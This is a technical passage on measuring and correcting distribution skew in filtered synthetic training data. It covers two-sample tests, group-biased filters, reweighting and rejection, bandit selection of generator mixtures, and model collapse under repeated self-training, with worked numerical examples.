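Four common tests compare a set of real images with a set of generated ones, usually through their embeddings. Even two random samples of real images differ by chance, so a developer should first score two halves of the real data against each other. That score is the target for the generated set, much as the pass rate of real images is the target for the outlier test.

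A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell real images from generated ones, then measures its accuracy on images held out from training. If the two distributions are identical, no classifier can do better than 50% except by luck. Otherwise, with equal numbers of real and generated images, the best possible accuracy is

1/2 + (total variation distance)/2.

The street photographs that passed the quality test have a total variation distance of 0.22 from the source, so a classifier shown equal numbers of each can tell them apart with at most 61% accuracy. With about 170 held-out images, the best possible classifier would detect this difference nine times out of ten at the 5% significance level. Detecting a distance of 0.02 equally reliably would take about 21,000 images.

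Accuracy near 50% can also mean the classifier is too weak, and accuracy near 100% may reflect a trivial trace of processing unrelated to the mix. Chameleon crops or pads photographs to make them square for DALL·E 2 and then converts the results back, which could leave such traces. Putting the real images through the same conversions would help with this problem.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, needs no trained classifier. It uses a kernel k, a measure of similarity like the one in the outlier test, and compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

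MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(real, generated).

Suppose k is 1 for two images of the same kind and 0 otherwise. For the filtered street photographs, MMD² is 0.22² + 0.06² + 0.16², or about 0.08. Chance differences between two samples of n images from the source are typically around 1.3/n with this kernel, so the shift would show clearly with 100 images in each set but not with 10. The result depends heavily on the kernel. A linear kernel compares only the average embeddings. A Gaussian kernel with a very small bandwidth gives almost no similarity between any two different images, so chance variation hides real differences.

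The Fréchet distance treats each set of embeddings as if it followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. If the means are μ₁ and μ₂ and the covariance matrices are C₁ and C₂, then

d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2)),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero even if their shapes are quite different. In one dimension, a set with half its values at −1 and half at +1 gets a perfect score against a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.

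Small samples also inflate this distance. With 100 independent features, each with variance 1, two samples of 1,000 images from the same distribution have an expected d² of about 5. A real shift of half a standard deviation in 20 of the features would add the same amount. With 10,000 images, the inflation falls to about 0.5. The most widely used version has 2,048 features, and developers commonly calculate it from 10,000 to 50,000 images.

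Precision and recall separate two kinds of mismatch between real and generated images. Each real embedding is given a ball that reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball constructed the same way around the generated images. Precision averages results for single images, so, like the outlier test, it cannot detect a lack of variety. The thousand identical portraits would have a precision of 100%, but their balls would have a radius of zero, so recall would be close to zero. An isolated real image can also have a very large ball, which lets poor generated images count towards precision.

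Recall shows whether the generated images cover the source, but not whether they do so in the right proportions. The street photographs illustrate this if each image counts only as day, dusk or night:

| Set | Best classifier accuracy | MMD² | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the source | 50% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Base generator | 55% | 0.02 | 100% | 100% |
| After the quality test | 61% | 0.08 | 100% | 100% |
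| Day scenes only | 75% | 0.38 | 100% | 50% |

Recall stays at 100% after the quality test because some night scenes remain, although their share is 4% instead of the source's 20%.

None of these tests detects copying. A generator that returned the training photographs would pass all four, even when its output was compared with held-out real images, because the training photographs are a fair sample of the source. Finding copies requires a separate search for near-duplicates.

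The groups that most need checking have the fewest real images. With 33 real Middle Eastern portraits and 33 generated ones, half of them held out, a classifier test would reliably detect a difference only if the total variation distance were above about 0.44. Recall would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. For groups this small, comparing a few labelled features, such as pose and setting, is more realistic than comparing full embeddings.

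### Filters that reject some groups and styles more often

Most of the evidence on unequal rejection comes from filters for web data. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited a filter that selects training data from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images. The filter uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, and keeps the highest-scoring 30%.

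The filter was more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, and it favoured data about Western countries. Some of the groups it excluded most were already under-represented in the unfiltered collection, a pattern that Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification. They inferred which group the data was about from the images, text and web addresses, so some labels will be wrong.

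It is hard to tell from web data whether a filter reacts to style or to content, because the two vary together. *Not Safe for All* (2026) separates them by rewriting the same prompts for image generators in several dialects while keeping their meaning. The filters in this study check safety, not quality, but they also give a pass or fail at a fixed threshold. One of them wrongly flagged these shares of harmless prompts:

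| Dialect | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% |
| African American Vernacular English | 32.4% |
| Indian English | 15.7% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% |

If 10% of a pool of harmless prompts were in Chicano English and the rest in Standard American English, this filter would reduce the Chicano English share to 6.9%. The direction of the error depends on the filter. Another filter in the study missed more of the toxic prompts when they were in dialect, so adding a second filter would not necessarily cancel the bias of the first.

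Text quality filters usually learn to recognise writing that resembles a trusted source. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested one that used Wikipedia as its model of good writing. That filter removed 15% of all sentences but only 6.5% of the harmful ones. The study also found that filtering strategies systematically penalise certain categories of people.

A filter can also favour a style too strongly. *Gaperon* (2025) tested how quality classifiers would rank questions from public benchmarks if they had leaked into web data. One widely used classifier ranked them so highly that keeping the top 5% of documents would retain almost all of the questions. This would make them about 20 times as common in the training data, the largest increase possible with a 5% cut. The Gaperon developers' own classifier had no such strong preference, so the effect depends on how a classifier is trained.

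These studies don't report rejection rates for Chameleon's tests, and Chameleon's raters may have had different biases from any of these filters. Developers can measure the biases in their own pipeline by recording every rejected sample with its group and comparing pass rates between groups, preferably on real images as well. If real images from one group fail more often than those from another, the test must be the cause, because the generator didn't make them.

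### Group quotas

The simplest correction is to keep generating until each group has enough accepted samples. Suppose a developer wants 1,000 accepted street photographs in the source proportions, which means 500 day, 300 dusk and 200 night scenes. If the prompt can specify the kind of scene, this takes about 556, 500 and 667 attempts, or roughly 1,720 in all. If it can't, only 3% of attempts give an accepted night scene, so the developer needs about 6,670 attempts and has to discard most of the accepted day scenes.

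In its portrait experiment, Chameleon accepted 231 images, although filling its quotas from the published group counts would take only 172. The preprint reports the same run on a different selection of 756 portraits, including 40 of Black people, 19 of Hispanic people and 10 of Middle Eastern people. Bringing each of these groups up to 100 takes 60 + 81 + 90 = 231 images. The published version seems to combine a new dataset with the old figures for the run.

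In that earlier dataset, nine of the ten real Middle Eastern portraits showed men. Augmentation added 90 synthetic portraits to meet the group's quota of 100, but there was almost no real data to check their content against.

Quotas only work for labelled properties. A developer can set them for combinations of properties, such as outdoor portraits of women over 60, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each added property.

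### Importance weights

Instead of generating more images, a developer can give the under-represented ones more weight in training. The correct weight is the share in the source divided by the share in the accepted set:

| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the source | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share in the accepted set | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Weight | 0.69 | 1.25 | 5.00 |

The weighted set has the right mix, but it contains less information than its size suggests. With 1,000 accepted images, 40 night scenes have to represent a fifth of the data, and any flaw in one of them counts five times. The effective sample size is a standard measure of this loss:

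(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The effective sample size here is 1,000²/1,722, or about 580, so an average calculated from the weighted images is roughly as precise as one from 580 images drawn directly from the source.

Capping the weights at 2 is a compromise that raises the effective sample size to about 880 and gives a KL(source, result) of 0.06, compared with 0.21 for the unweighted set. Reweighting cannot restore a kind of image that the test always rejects.

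### Rejection by density ratio

Weights are awkward if the developer wants to publish an ordinary dataset, where each image counts once. The developer can instead convert the weights into probabilities of keeping each image. Dividing each weight by the largest one gives probabilities of 0.14 for day scenes, 0.25 for dusk and 1 for night. Out of 1,000 accepted images, this leaves 100 day, 60 dusk and 40 night scenes. The mix is exact, but only 200 images remain, far fewer than the weighted set's effective sample size of 580.

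For content without labels, a discriminator can estimate the ratio, as Azadi and colleagues do. To correct for a quality filter as well, it should compare real images with accepted ones rather than with all generated ones. The ratio then reflects both the generator's skew and the filter's. If the discriminator can identify generated images by some processing trace, it will give nearly all of them a ratio close to zero. Training it only on the features that should match, such as setting and pose, would reduce this problem.

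The budgeted rule of Verine, Pydi and colleagues lets the developer choose how many images to give up. Applied to the 1,000 accepted street photographs, it gives these results:

| Images kept | Day | Dusk | Night | KL(source, result) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72% | 24% | 4% | 0.21 |
| 800 | 65% | 30% | 5% | 0.15 |
| 500 | 58% | 35% | 8% | 0.07 |
| 300 | 54% | 33% | 13% | 0.02 |
| 200 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |

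The quality test had already rejected a quarter of the generated images, so an exact match keeps only 15% of the generator's output. Stopping at 300 images removes about 90% of the divergence and keeps 50% more images than the exact match.

The same figures apply to the removal step that Erfanian and colleagues suggest. Regenerating the removed images won't help if the replacements come from the same prompts and pass through the same test, because they will have the same skew. It is better to request the missing kinds of scene. Adding 192 dusk scenes and 248 night scenes to the 1,000 accepted images would restore the source mix without discarding anything. This would take about 1,150 attempts if the prompt can specify the kind.

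Developers of language models often filter documents by a density ratio instead of a probability. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) studied filters that train a classifier to separate a small, trusted set of documents from ordinary web text, then keep the highest-scoring web documents. A perfect classifier would rank documents by the ratio of their density in the trusted set to their density in the web text. The filter therefore removes documents that are common in both, even if they are typical of the trusted set.

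They trained language models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections and measured how well each model predicted the trusted documents. For most trusted sets, prediction improved at first and then got worse. For two of them, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the trusted documents worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. Importance sampling, which is designed to reproduce the trusted distribution, gave better predictions.

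But a closer match didn't always make the model more useful. When the trusted set was a general collection of instructions and answers, the cut-off led to higher accuracy than importance sampling on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. When the trusted set was ARC-Easy itself, importance sampling did better. Nait Saada and colleagues explain that the cut-off favours the part of a trusted set that most resembles common benchmarks. Matching the source is therefore most justified when the real data closely represents how people will use the model.

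## Rewards computed from a whole set or from the model trained on it

Quotas, weights and density-ratio rejection correct a skewed set after a pipeline has generated it. A developer can instead include the set-level measurement in the reward, so that the bandit or the generator learns to avoid the skew. A developer can also base the reward on how much samples improve the model trained on them.

### Why the best policy becomes a mixture

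Suppose the source is half cats and half dogs. One generator makes only cats, which pass the tests 95% of the time, and another makes only dogs, which pass 90% of the time. If a bandit sends a share a of its attempts to the cat generator, its average reward for passing is 0.95a + 0.90(1 − a). This is highest when a = 1, so the bandit settles on making only cats.

The accepted set can instead be scored by its MMD from the source, with a similarity of 1 for two animals of the same kind and 0 otherwise. If a share c of the accepted images are cats, MMD² is 2(c − 0.5)². This is 0.5 for only cats and zero for an even mixture, so the best policy uses both generators. Collecting 1,000 accepted images takes about 1,082 attempts with the even mixture and 1,053 with cats alone.

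A quota would give the same result here, but a set score can also respond to features that nobody has labelled, such as framing or lighting.

### Mixture-UCB

Rezaei, Farnia and Li (2024), in *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse*, designed a bandit that looks for the best mixture of generators. It minimises a loss of the form

L = average of κ(x, x′) + average of f(x),

where x and x′ are two independent samples from the mixture. The function κ measures similarity between samples, and f depends on one sample alone. For MMD, κ is the kernel and f(x) is −2 times the average similarity between x and the real images. If κ is zero everywhere, only f remains and the problem is an ordinary bandit.

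When a share αᵢ of the samples comes from generator i, the loss is quadratic in the shares:

L(α) = Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼKᵢⱼ + Σᵢ αᵢfᵢ.

Kᵢⱼ is the average similarity between a sample from generator i and one from generator j, and fᵢ is the average of f for generator i. With cats and dogs, the loss is a² + (1 − a)² − 1, which is lowest at a = 0.5.

A penalty for each attempt can go into f. Suppose each draw requires generating images until one passes. The best share of cats is then 51.5% if each attempt adds 1 to the loss, and 65% if each adds 10.

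The algorithm, Mixture-UCB, works as follows:

1. Draw one sample from every generator.
2. Estimate K and f by averaging over all the samples so far.
3. Find the shares α that minimise the estimated loss minus Σᵢ αᵢεᵢ.
4. Pick a generator at random according to those shares, draw a sample from it, and return to step 2.

The exploration bonus for generator i is

εᵢ = Δ_L √(β ln t/(2nᵢ)) + Δ_κ/nᵢ,

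where t is the total number of samples, nᵢ is the number from generator i, and β sets the strength of exploration. Δ_κ and Δ_f are the ranges of κ and f, and Δ_L is 2Δ_κ + Δ_f. The last term allows for the fact that the estimate of K compares each sample with itself.

After 80 cats and 20 dogs, with β = 4, the bonuses are 0.69 for the cat generator and 1.41 for the dog generator. They raise the probability that the next draw is a dog from 50% to 68%. A faster version skips the optimisation in step 3 and picks the generator whose next sample would reduce the loss of the current set most steeply, which here is always the dog generator.

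Rezaei and colleagues prove that after T samples from m generators, the expected loss of the whole collection exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

4Δ_L √(β m ln T/T).

The bound includes the samples drawn for exploration, so the pipeline can keep them all. No algorithm can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case, but its constants are large. In the example, a set of only cats is 0.5 above the minimum, and the bound doesn't fall below 0.5 until about 20,000 images. The bound applies only to the version with the optimisation. For the experiments, the researchers chose Δ_L and Δ_κ using a validation subset.

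They tested the algorithms on five generators of faces and four of bedrooms. The scores below are MMD² between image embeddings, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The algorithms drew 8,000 images, and the researchers averaged ten runs:

| | Best single generator | Mixture-UCB, faster version | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.355 | 1.334 | 1.273 |
| Bedrooms | 1.513 | 1.434 | 1.369 |

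The bandit achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement on faces and just over half on bedrooms. The gain on faces is smaller than the standard deviation of the best single generator's score (0.028), so it is weak evidence by itself.

Mixing generators raised recall on faces to 0.573, from 0.515 for the best single generator. On bedrooms it lowered recall from 0.641 to 0.599, because part of the set came from a generator with lower recall. Mixing can't raise average sample quality above that of the best single generator, because average quality, like the acceptance rate, is a linear score.

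Some of the experiments maximised variety alone, using a score that estimates how many distinct kinds of image a set contains. Mixing three generators, each making one breed of dog, raised this score from 1.5 to 3. The score doesn't compare the set with real images. If 80% of the real animals were cats, the score would still be highest at an even split, while MMD would be lowest at 80% cats. Broken images can also count as variety, so Rezaei and colleagues tried adding a quality score in a test where one of the four generators made pictures of the wrong subject.

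### Exploration without a bonus

LinUCB needs its exploration bonus to recover from unlucky early results. Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2026), in *Mixture-Greedy for Online Generative Model Selection*, found that a bonus can be unnecessary when the score favours a mixture. Their algorithm is Mixture-UCB without the bonus. On every dataset and score they compared, Mixture-UCB converged faster with a smaller bonus and fastest with none.

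The example of cats and dogs shows why this can happen. After one image from each generator, the estimated loss is already lowest at an even mixture, so the algorithm keeps sampling both. The bonus only makes each generator's share fluctuate.

For the face generators, the best mixture had a Fréchet distance of 155.13 from the real images, compared with 164.13 for the best single generator. Mixture-Greedy's measured distance fell from about 260 after 1,000 images to 155 after 7,000, but some of that fall must be due to the small-sample inflation described earlier, which shrinks as images are added.

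Their guarantee for the Fréchet distance requires every generator to be useful, meaning that any mixture with almost none of one generator must be worse than the best mixture by a fixed margin. The researchers checked this by removing generators one at a time, but they removed only those with a positive share in the best mixture. On faces, three of the five generators had shares of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, so the other two had none. The assumption therefore fails for the full set of five, and the theorem doesn't apply, although the algorithm still worked well. A developer with some useless generators would have only the experiments to rely on.

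### Mixtures that depend on the prompt

A pipeline with many prompts needs variety among the answers to similar prompts. A picture of a car doesn't add useful variety when the prompt asked for a cat. *DAK-UCB* (Jafari and Farnia, 2026) therefore multiplies the similarity between two prompts by the similarity between their outputs, so outputs count as repetitive only if both similarities are high. For each new prompt, its bandit algorithm predicts each generator's quality and variety from results on similar prompts, then picks the generator with the best weighted total of the two.

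In one test, DAK-UCB chose between two options that both used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, but one always drew a young man. Over 500 prompts about people, DAK-UCB chose the other option 78.2% of the time. A bandit that scored only how well each image fitted its prompt chose the two about equally often, because a picture of a young man jogging fits the prompt "an individual jogging" well.

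DAK-UCB picks one generator per prompt, and a second version picks a mixture of generators. The mixture helps when each generator's outputs are repetitive in a different way. When asked repeatedly for a sentence about a vibrant North American city, Llama 3.2 mostly wrote about New Orleans, Gemma 3 about Chicago and Qwen2 about New York. The mixture's output was more varied than that of any single model, though it still favoured only three cities.

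### A discriminator as the reward

A discriminator can turn a comparison of distributions into a reward for a single image. In the generative adversarial networks that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, the generator and the discriminator train together, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. One possible reward is ln(D/(1 − D)), where D is the discriminator's output. With an optimal discriminator, the average of this reward over the generator's images is −KL(generator, source).

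If a generator makes 80% cats and 20% dogs, and the source is half cats and half dogs, each cat gets a reward of ln(0.5/0.8), or −0.47, and each dog gets ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. A fixed acceptance test would reward a good cat and a good dog equally.

These rewards are right only for the current generator. If the generator trains too long against this discriminator, it will make only dogs. The next discriminator then gives dogs −0.69 and cats an unlimited reward, and the generator swings back to making cats. Developers alternate small updates to the two networks to avoid this, but the networks can still oscillate. Training can also become unstable when the discriminator becomes too good. With the original training loss, a generator whose images the discriminator always recognises as generated gets almost no signal about how to improve.

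As with any graded reward, the generator can also lose variety by repeating its highest-scoring image, at least until the discriminator learns to score that image lower. In 2016, Salimans and colleagues proposed letting the discriminator compare each image with the rest of its batch so that it can detect repetition.

For a bandit, every update to the discriminator amounts to a new test, so the pipeline would have to keep rescoring its stored images.

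### Sharing credit for a set

To train a generator on a set score, we have to decide how much reward each sample gets. Suppose the source is half cats and half dogs, and a batch contains five cats and three dogs. The batch's MMD² is 0.031, and the simplest approach gives all eight images the same reward, −0.031. Over many batches the generator learns to produce more dogs, but the signal is noisy because the cats and dogs in any one batch get the same reward.

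A more precise approach is to remove one image and measure the change in MMD². Removing one of the cats lowers MMD² to 0.010, so that cat made the set worse by 0.021. Removing one of the dogs raises it to 0.092, so that dog improved the set by 0.061.

Using the pairwise structure of the score takes less computation. Jafari and Farnia show how to divide such scores into labels for single samples, which lets their bandit learn from one output per prompt. For MMD, an image's label is its average similarity to the generated images minus its average similarity to the real ones. Each cat in the batch gets 0.625 − 0.5, or 0.125, and each dog gets −0.125. Using the negative of the label as the reward favours dogs until the mix is even. The labels depend on the other samples, so the pipeline has to recalculate them as the generator changes.

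Small batches can introduce a bias. Suppose 80% of the source images are cats, and training minimises the average MMD² of batches of eight, counting each image's similarity to itself. The best generator for that objective makes 84% cats, because a batch's mix varies less by chance when one kind dominates. Leaving out the self-comparisons brings the best share of cats back to 80%.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) applies individual credit to language models. A classifier groups the answers to a prompt by meaning, and each answer's reward combines its quality with how much it differs from the others. On competition mathematics, this led to higher pass@1 and pass@k than rewarding quality alone. The divergence-based remedies described earlier have a similar aim but don't compare answers directly.

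For image generators, Jafari and Farnia cite work from 2024 that used reinforcement learning with a diversity reward. They also cite a 2026 method that steers each image during generation to reduce the MMD from a target distribution, without changing the generator's weights.

### Validation gain as the reward

A set can match the source and still add little to what a model has already learned. The most direct test of usefulness is to train the model on the new samples and measure the improvement on real data.

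Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, do this for a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. A language model writes new examples, and the pipeline keeps those that the classifier gets wrong and that three judge models all label as intended. It then groups them into clusters, called failure modes, such as errors involving negation or numbers. A bandit decides whether to include each cluster, the classifier retrains on a mixture of old and new examples, and the bandit receives the reward

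gain on difficult examples − β_f × loss on ordinary examples − β_c × share of the data budget used.

The first two terms come from two validation sets, and the weights β_f and β_c set the trade-off. Every cluster the bandit chose gets the same reward, so if two clusters helped and a third did harm, all three get equal credit until later rounds separate them. Kazoom and colleagues decided against rewarding examples individually because they would have to retrain the classifier for each one, and one of their pools held 6,637 examples.

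| Benchmark | Original classifier (%) | With generated data, no judges (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.5 | 91.7 | 92.6 |
| ANLI | 75.0 | 78.9 | 81.0 |
| MultiNLI | 54.7 | 70.0 | 72.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding generated data at all. The judges and the selection together added between 1 and 2 points. The comparison doesn't include a version with randomly chosen clusters, so the bandit's own contribution is unknown.

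### Gradient-based rewards

A gradient shows how a small change in the weights would affect the model's loss, so it can predict a sample's usefulness without a full round of retraining. *Adaptive Data Augmentation with Multi-armed Bandit* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients this way in a system called AdaMAB, which trains a small network on top of a fixed embedding model, starting from two to five real examples per class.

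In AdaMAB, each class is an arm. In each round, AdaMAB calculates the average gradient for every class and uses the mean of these averages as its target. For each class, it then predicts how far the gradient of the whole training set would be from the target if a few more examples of that class were added. It picks the class for which the squared distance minus an exploration bonus is smallest, and a generator makes new samples of that class. The bonus is larger for classes with few examples.

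With the embedding model CLIP, the results on photographs were as follows:

| Training data | 37 pet breeds (%) | 102 flowers (%) | 200 bird species (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real examples only | 91.0 | 90.6 | 62.4 |
| Plus random synthetic examples | 91.9 | 90.3 | 65.0 |
| Plus examples chosen by AdaMAB | 93.2 | 93.2 | 68.6 |

Removing the exploration bonus lowered accuracy in every case that Tang and colleagues tested, the opposite of the Mixture-Greedy result. AdaMAB's objective also favours a balance between options, so the shape of the objective can't explain the difference. Noise is a more likely reason, because AdaMAB estimates gradients from a handful of examples while the model is changing.

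The target gives every class equal weight, which is wrong if the source is unbalanced. It also includes the synthetic examples already in the training set, so a consistent flaw in the generator becomes part of the target. In some cases, accuracy fell once the synthetic data grew large, which Tang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety.

Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, score synthetic samples using only real data as the reference. Their system, FROST, keeps a running average R of the gradients from real training batches and gives a synthetic sample with gradient g the score R·g. A training step of size η on that sample should lower the loss on real data by about η(R·g). For example, if R is (2, 1), a sample with gradient (1, 1) scores 3 and should lower the loss, while one with gradient (−1, 1) scores −1 and should raise it. To save computing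 time, FROST uses only the gradients of one part of the model, such as the output layer.

FROST is a filter rather than a bandit, but its score could serve as a reward. It compares the average score of each synthetic batch with the mean of recent batches. If the average is close to that mean or up to one standard deviation above it, FROST keeps the whole batch. Otherwise, it removes individual samples with low or extremely high scores.

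The upper limit matters because, in one test, a bandit that simply maximised the score would have chosen the worse batches. The researchers continued training the same model for 30 steps on batches with either moderate or high scores. The high-scoring batches gave a higher peak early on but ended at 57.2% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for the moderate ones.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, FROST dropped about a quarter of the synthetic images. For images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, this raised accuracy from 79.5% to 80.6%, while dropping the same number at random gave 79.3%. For two newer generators, the gain was about 0.6 points, or roughly 60 of the 10,000 test images. The clearest benefit was in an advertising system. Its synthetic examples paired real purchases with guesses about which advertisement had led to them. Compared with using real data alone, adding all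 of these examples raised the prediction error by 0.211%, while adding only those that FROST kept lowered it by 0.096%.

Like Chameleon's tests, FROST scores samples one at a time, so two copies of an image in the same batch get the same score. But the reference changes during training. Once the model classifies cats well, real cat images contribute little to R, and further synthetic cat images get lower scores.

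*GenDataAgent* (2025) uses the classifier's feedback earlier, when deciding what to generate. During training, it creates images to complement the real examples that are marginal for the classifier, and it favours synthetic images whose gradients vary more. FROST's score has a direction as well as a size, so it can distinguish a sample that should reduce the loss on real data from one that only produces large updates.

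### Cost, delay, noise and overfitting

| Reward | Work for each reward | When it arrives | Main source of noise | What the learner can overfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail bit | Run the tests once | After each sample | Chance and test errors | Flaws in the tests |
| Set score | Compare the sample with the rest of the set | After each sample, but unreliable for small sets | Small sets | The embedding and the real reference images |
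| Discriminator | Run the discriminator, and keep retraining it | After each sample | A changing discriminator | Irrelevant traces in the images |
| Gradient agreement | Calculate a gradient | During each training step | Noisy gradients | The real training data |
| Validation gain | Retrain and test the model | After each round | Training randomness and a finite validation set | The validation set |

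The delay is a serious problem for small pipelines. Chameleon's portrait run produced 307 images, each with a pass/fail reward. Retraining a classifier after every 50 images would have produced only six rewards.

Each of those six rewards would also be noisy. Suppose the validation set has 2,000 examples and retraining changes whether the model is right on 5% of them. The measured gain then has a standard error of about √(0.05/2,000), or 0.5 percentage points. If one option truly improves accuracy by half a percentage point more than another, the pipeline needs about eight retrainings per option before the difference is twice its standard error. Randomness in training would increase the number of retrainings needed.

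Reusing the same validation set also biases the results. If 50 equally good policies are each scored with an independent standard error of 0.5 points, the one with the highest score will appear about 1.1 points better than it is. The remedy is again a held-out check, this time on separate real data. When a dataset has only a few dozen real images of some group, setting enough of them aside may be harder than retraining the model. In that case, validation gain is more practical for a few large decisions, such as which mask or threshold to use, than for choosing the guide for each image.

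## Training models on filtered output, once and repeatedly

A dataset of accepted samples usually becomes training data for another model. If that model then generates the next dataset, its errors carry over into the new data. Repeatedly fine-tuning a generator on its own accepted samples is one version of this loop. Developers can also create the loop unintentionally, because new models train on web data that includes the output of older ones.

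### Collapse without a filter

Model collapse is the decline of a model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output. It happens partly by chance. Suppose night scenes make up 2% of a generator's output, and each new generator trains on 100 images from the last. There is a 13% chance that those 100 images include no night scene, leaving the next generator no example to learn from. Averages also drift, and if each model estimates an average from 100 samples of the previous model's output, the typical error after 100 rounds is about as large as the spread of the data.

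Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, list three known remedies for model collapse: accumulating data or enlarging the synthetic set each round, mixing in real data, and changing the algorithm, for instance by resampling some tokens. Larger synthetic sets limit the collapse but add no new information, whereas a filter can add some if its test reflects something the generator hasn't learned.

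### Repeated rounds converge to the centre of the test

Yi and colleagues analyse a one-dimensional case that shows how this works. Suppose photographs vary only in brightness, and real ones have an average brightness of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model learns the average from its training data and always generates images with a standard deviation of 1. A test passes images with brightness between −1 and 2, and the next model trains on those. The accepted range is centred on 0.5, so the test favours bright images.

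Suppose the first model had very little real data and learned an average of −0.6. With enough samples to rule out chance, later rounds go as follows:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average brightness | −0.60 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The first round removes nearly all the error, and every later round adds some back. A model that started at the true average would also end at 0.5. Yi and colleagues prove that, for any bounded range, the average converges to the centre of that range as the number of accepted samples per round grows. They call this point the verifier's "knowledge center".

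Ranges with the same centre converge to the same point, and their width affects only the speed. Close to the centre, each round leaves 55% of the remaining distance with this range, which is 3 units wide. A range 2 units wide leaves 29%, and one 5 units wide leaves 91%.

A test with a minimum and no maximum has no centre, so the model's average output never settles. If the test passes everything above −1, an average that starts at 0 rises to 0.29, 0.48 and 0.62 over three rounds of training, and eventually exceeds any limit.

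The main theorem extends this to linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y from a list of features x using weights θ. The test has weights of its own, θ_c, and passes a sample if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where r sets how selective the test is and σ_c allows for noise. The bias of the test is the distance between θ_c and the true weights. Yi and colleagues choose the synthetic features along perpendicular directions, which splits the problem into separate copies of the brightness example. After k rounds,

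average of ‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ × (average of ‖θ₀ − θ_c‖²) + noise,

where ρ is less than 1 and the noise vanishes as the number of accepted samples per round grows. The true weights appear nowhere in this bound. The loop reaches them only if the test is already centred on them.

### When a single round helps

One round can still help because the filter removes some of the random error that a small real dataset leaves behind. In the brightness example, with n₀ real images and n₁ accepted synthetic ones, the average squared error falls or rises from 1/n₀ to about

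m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀ + m₂/n₁.

If the generator were perfect, the test would shift the average of its images by m₁, reduce their variance from 1 to m₂, and leave them with a skew of m₃. The first term is the bias the test adds, and the others are mostly variance. Since m₂ is always less than 1, a test centred on the truth improves the model whenever it accepts enough samples.

With 100 real images, the starting error is 0.010. Adding 1,000 accepted images lowers it to 0.0036 if the test accepts values from −1.5 to 1.5. If the test accepts values from −1 to 2, the bias term alone is 0.053, about five times the original error. For a range of this width, adding accepted images leaves the error unchanged when the range's centre is about 0.18 from the true value. With 10,000 real images and 100,000 accepted ones, that distance shrinks to about 0.018, so improving a better starting model requires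 a more accurate test.

### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues also tried the loop on a variational autoencoder, a small image generator that makes handwritten digits on request. They first trained it on only 500 real images. In each round, a discriminator scored the generated digits for realism, and the top 10% for each digit became the next training set. Selecting separately for each digit kept the easy digits from crowding out the rest.

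After 40 rounds, the best model had a Fréchet distance of 21.17 from real digits, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. Models trained on unfiltered output got much worse. But the strongest discriminator had trained on all 60,000 real images, so the test was passing information from those images to the generator. With weaker discriminators, trained on fewer images, progress stopped early or reversed. When the generator also started from all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but did not improve the generator, which is consistent with the break-even calculation.

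A second measure, a loss based on how well the model accounts for real digits, improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds. It then rose to about 111 by round 50, even though the Fréchet distance was still improving. The model trained on all the real images had a loss of 92. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 more synthetic images per round changed how quickly the model improved at first but hardly affected the final loss, which fits the theorem.

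An experiment on text began with a 135-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on an eighth of a collection of news articles and summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones became the training data for the next round. Scores rose and then levelled off with this filter, but fluctuated around the starting point without it.

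This filter used the reference answers, which a developer who has them could train on directly. The experiment therefore shows what a nearly ideal filter could achieve, but it is little evidence of how well filters work without references.

### Preferences that remove variety

The theorem can't show a loss of variety, because its model always generates with the same spread. If the brightness model also relearned its spread, the filter would narrow that spread. For a model already centred on 0.5, the variance would fall from 1 to 0.55, 0.43 and 0.37 over three rounds.

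Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a loop in which the whole distribution can change. Image services often offer four pictures for a prompt, and the one the user picks may end up in a public dataset. In their model, a user picks one of K samples, each with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the sample's reward. The next generator trains only on the picked samples.

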